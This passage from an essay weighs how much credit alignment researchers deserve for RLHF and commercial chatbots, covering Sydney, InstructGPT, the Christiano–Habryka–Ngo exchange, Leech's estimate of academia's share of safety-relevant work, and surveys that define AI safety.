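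Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to support the view that chatbots need RLHF to be commercially viable. It behaved so erratically in early 2023 that Habryka called it "economically unviable", and he believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano answered that Microsoft had just trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although both lacked RLHF. Because Sydney was badly built, it is weak evidence of how well training by imitation could work at its best.

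Ngo agrees with Habryka and cites OpenAI's finding that its human raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. He takes the larger model to be one that had already learned from human-written answers. OpenAI mentions only GPT-3, and if that means the model without that training, the comparison shows the combined value of imitation and reinforcement learning and doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added. Ngo also reports the researcher Beth Barnes's caution that InstructGPT had probably learned the tastes of those particular raters.

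### Removing one person or everyone

On whether another company would have done the work, Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unimpressed, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have refused if someone had convinced him that the work would speed up commercialization. Habryka wanted an example of a team with no connection to Christiano.

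Ngo concludes that when alignment researchers told themselves someone else would build these chatbots anyway, that person was usually another alignment researcher. DeepMind's first chatbot of this type, Sparrow, came from a group led by Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI. Anthropic's early assistant came from Amodei and others who had left OpenAI, and they presented it as alignment research. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Several researchers joined the WebGPT project because they hoped it would make models more honest.

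The answer depends on whose absence we imagine. Without Christiano, Irving would probably still have started with human feedback, since he was keen on it when he arrived, and the delay might have been short. If nobody had worried about advanced AI, Irving would not have been there either, and Anthropic probably would not exist. A community can therefore have large but-for credit even when each of its members has very little.

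OpenAI had published the method, so the other laboratories didn't need to invent it. If unconnected laboratories had adopted it at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in two and a half years would be about 8 percent. At one every three years, the chance would be 43 percent. This favors a wait of years over one of months, although few laboratories had a language model good enough to justify the effort, and the rate would surely have risen once more of them did. Demis Hassabis recalled of Sparrow that "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy," which suggests that the step wasn't obvious to everyone with the means to take it. A fair guess is that alignment researchers brought the finished product forward by one to three years, and that without them companies would have relied longer on imitation.

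A commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had no net effect. Christiano replied that doing things "sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science. It follows that if alignment researchers count two extra years of safety experiments as a benefit of their work, they should count two extra years of commercial pressure as a cost. A commenter on Ngo's essay compared counting only the benefits to accounting fraud.

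People can also delay research, which is even harder to credit because the evidence is the absence of a paper. In early 2023 Jan Kulveit's alignment group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to work through a problem in writing. The group didn't publish them, and Kulveit says it got roughly no credit for this. Another commenter had urged EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicize chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. He no longer knows whether it made any difference. If such restraint worked, the time advance for those ideas was negative.

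Ngo doubts that anyone, especially someone with a reason to prefer one answer, can judge such counterfactuals reliably. That concern is fair to raise about Christiano, who was assessing his own past. It also applies to Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI and now regrets his role there.

### An attempt at a total

Leech tried to estimate how much of the work relevant to AI safety came from outside the safety community altogether. He started with the number of academics working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000, and estimated the share of their work that would help with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. His formula for the relevant share is

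$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL).$$

Here $C$ is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and $S$ is the share that aims to make present systems safe. $CS$ is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and $SL$ is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. $CS$ and $SL$ are each single numbers, not products.

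Suppose, with invented inputs, that $C = 0.9$, $CS = 0.05$, $SL = 0.2$ and $S = 0.02$. The first term is 0.009 and the second is 0.004, so 1.3 percent of the research is relevant, equivalent to the work of 1,170 out of 90,000 academics. Leech then assumed that work by people who aren't trying to solve the long-term problem is 80 percent less effective, which reduces the equivalent to 234 people. A roundup of the safety community's research in 2019 included about 110 researchers, so even with the discount, academia would have contributed about twice as much as the safety community.

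In this example, more than two thirds of the total comes from people who are trying to make AI more capable. There are so many of them that a small overlap with safety work adds more to the total than all the academics who work on safety directly.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave Leech's picture about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right. He thought the safety community did something like 70 percent of the work, weighted by value, because the core problems need focused attention and people trying to do something else are unlikely to solve them. In the example, if 110 people account for 70 percent of the value, the academics' 30 percent is worth about 47 people. That is 4 percent of 1,170, so the discount would have to be 96 percent instead of 80.

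Shlegeris also noticed that Leech's examples didn't fit his headcount. To check the model, Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about 20 years. He then named two from the safety community in a single year that seemed more significant than any of them, including Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimization. If academia produced twice as much, one would expect its best results to look better.

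But the list can't refute the headcount either. Leech wrote down whatever examples he happened to know, and argued that if even he could think of nine, there were probably many more. Someone who spends all day with alignment researchers will also remember their papers more easily and may judge importance by their standards. A proper comparison would have independent experts rate a random sample of work from both groups. Leech said he would welcome any measure of productivity to replace the headcount, and later said that his post's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

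The formula measures how useful academic research is to alignment, not whether either group influenced the other, so even perfect numbers wouldn't settle how much credit the analogies deserve. A large academic share makes it more likely that somebody would have found shortcut learning without alignment writers, and we already know that somebody did. But we can't use it to estimate how much later anyone would have found goal misgeneralization without them.

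### What counts as safety

$SL$ is the least certain input, and it matters most because it multiplies both terms. If the other inputs are unchanged, the result is proportional to $SL$.

| Share of short-term safety work that helps in the long term ($SL$) | Equivalent academics | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 117 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 1,170 | 234 |
| 0.8 | 4,680 | 936 |

Someone who thinks that advanced AI will fail in entirely new ways will choose the first row, which credits the safety community with most of the work, while someone who expects it to fail much as present systems do will choose the last. One commenter on Leech's post was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics and had to build further models to catch unusual images and check that each scan showed the right body part. That could be called routine engineering or research on distribution shift, and his employer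 would have paid for it either way. Another commenter couldn't say whether ignorance of catastrophic risk makes a researcher's work 10 percent or 98 percent less useful.

Surveys of published papers have the same problem. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found much work on practical problems with present systems, including interpretability and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. They argue for a definition of safety that includes this work. Under that definition, the shortcut-learning paper is safety research, and alignment writers produced only a small part of the field. If "safety" instead means preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI, alignment writers produced most of the field, but only because the definition excludes nearly everyone else. The review also leaves out most forum posts.

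Co-authorship is harder to redefine, since two people either wrote a paper together or didn't, though someone still has to decide which papers belong to which field. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped 6,442 papers from 12 machine learning and language-processing conferences. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, which concerns present harms such as bias, and about 5 percent of the papers accounted for over 85 percent of the links between the two fields. Such a map can show where ideas could have passed between fields, and it suggests that a few people carried most of the ideas that did, but it can't show which direction those ideas moved.

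RLHF would be hard to place on any of these maps. In 2009 it was a way to teach a program Tetris, in 2017 it was alignment research, and by 2022 it was part of a product. Christiano warns against assuming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. A keyword search would count a paper on InstructGPT as safety research if it contained the word "alignment" and would miss TAMER, though the two share a basic idea. It would also miss that Christiano took up the problem because he was worried about what came after it, which is the fact that matters most for credit.
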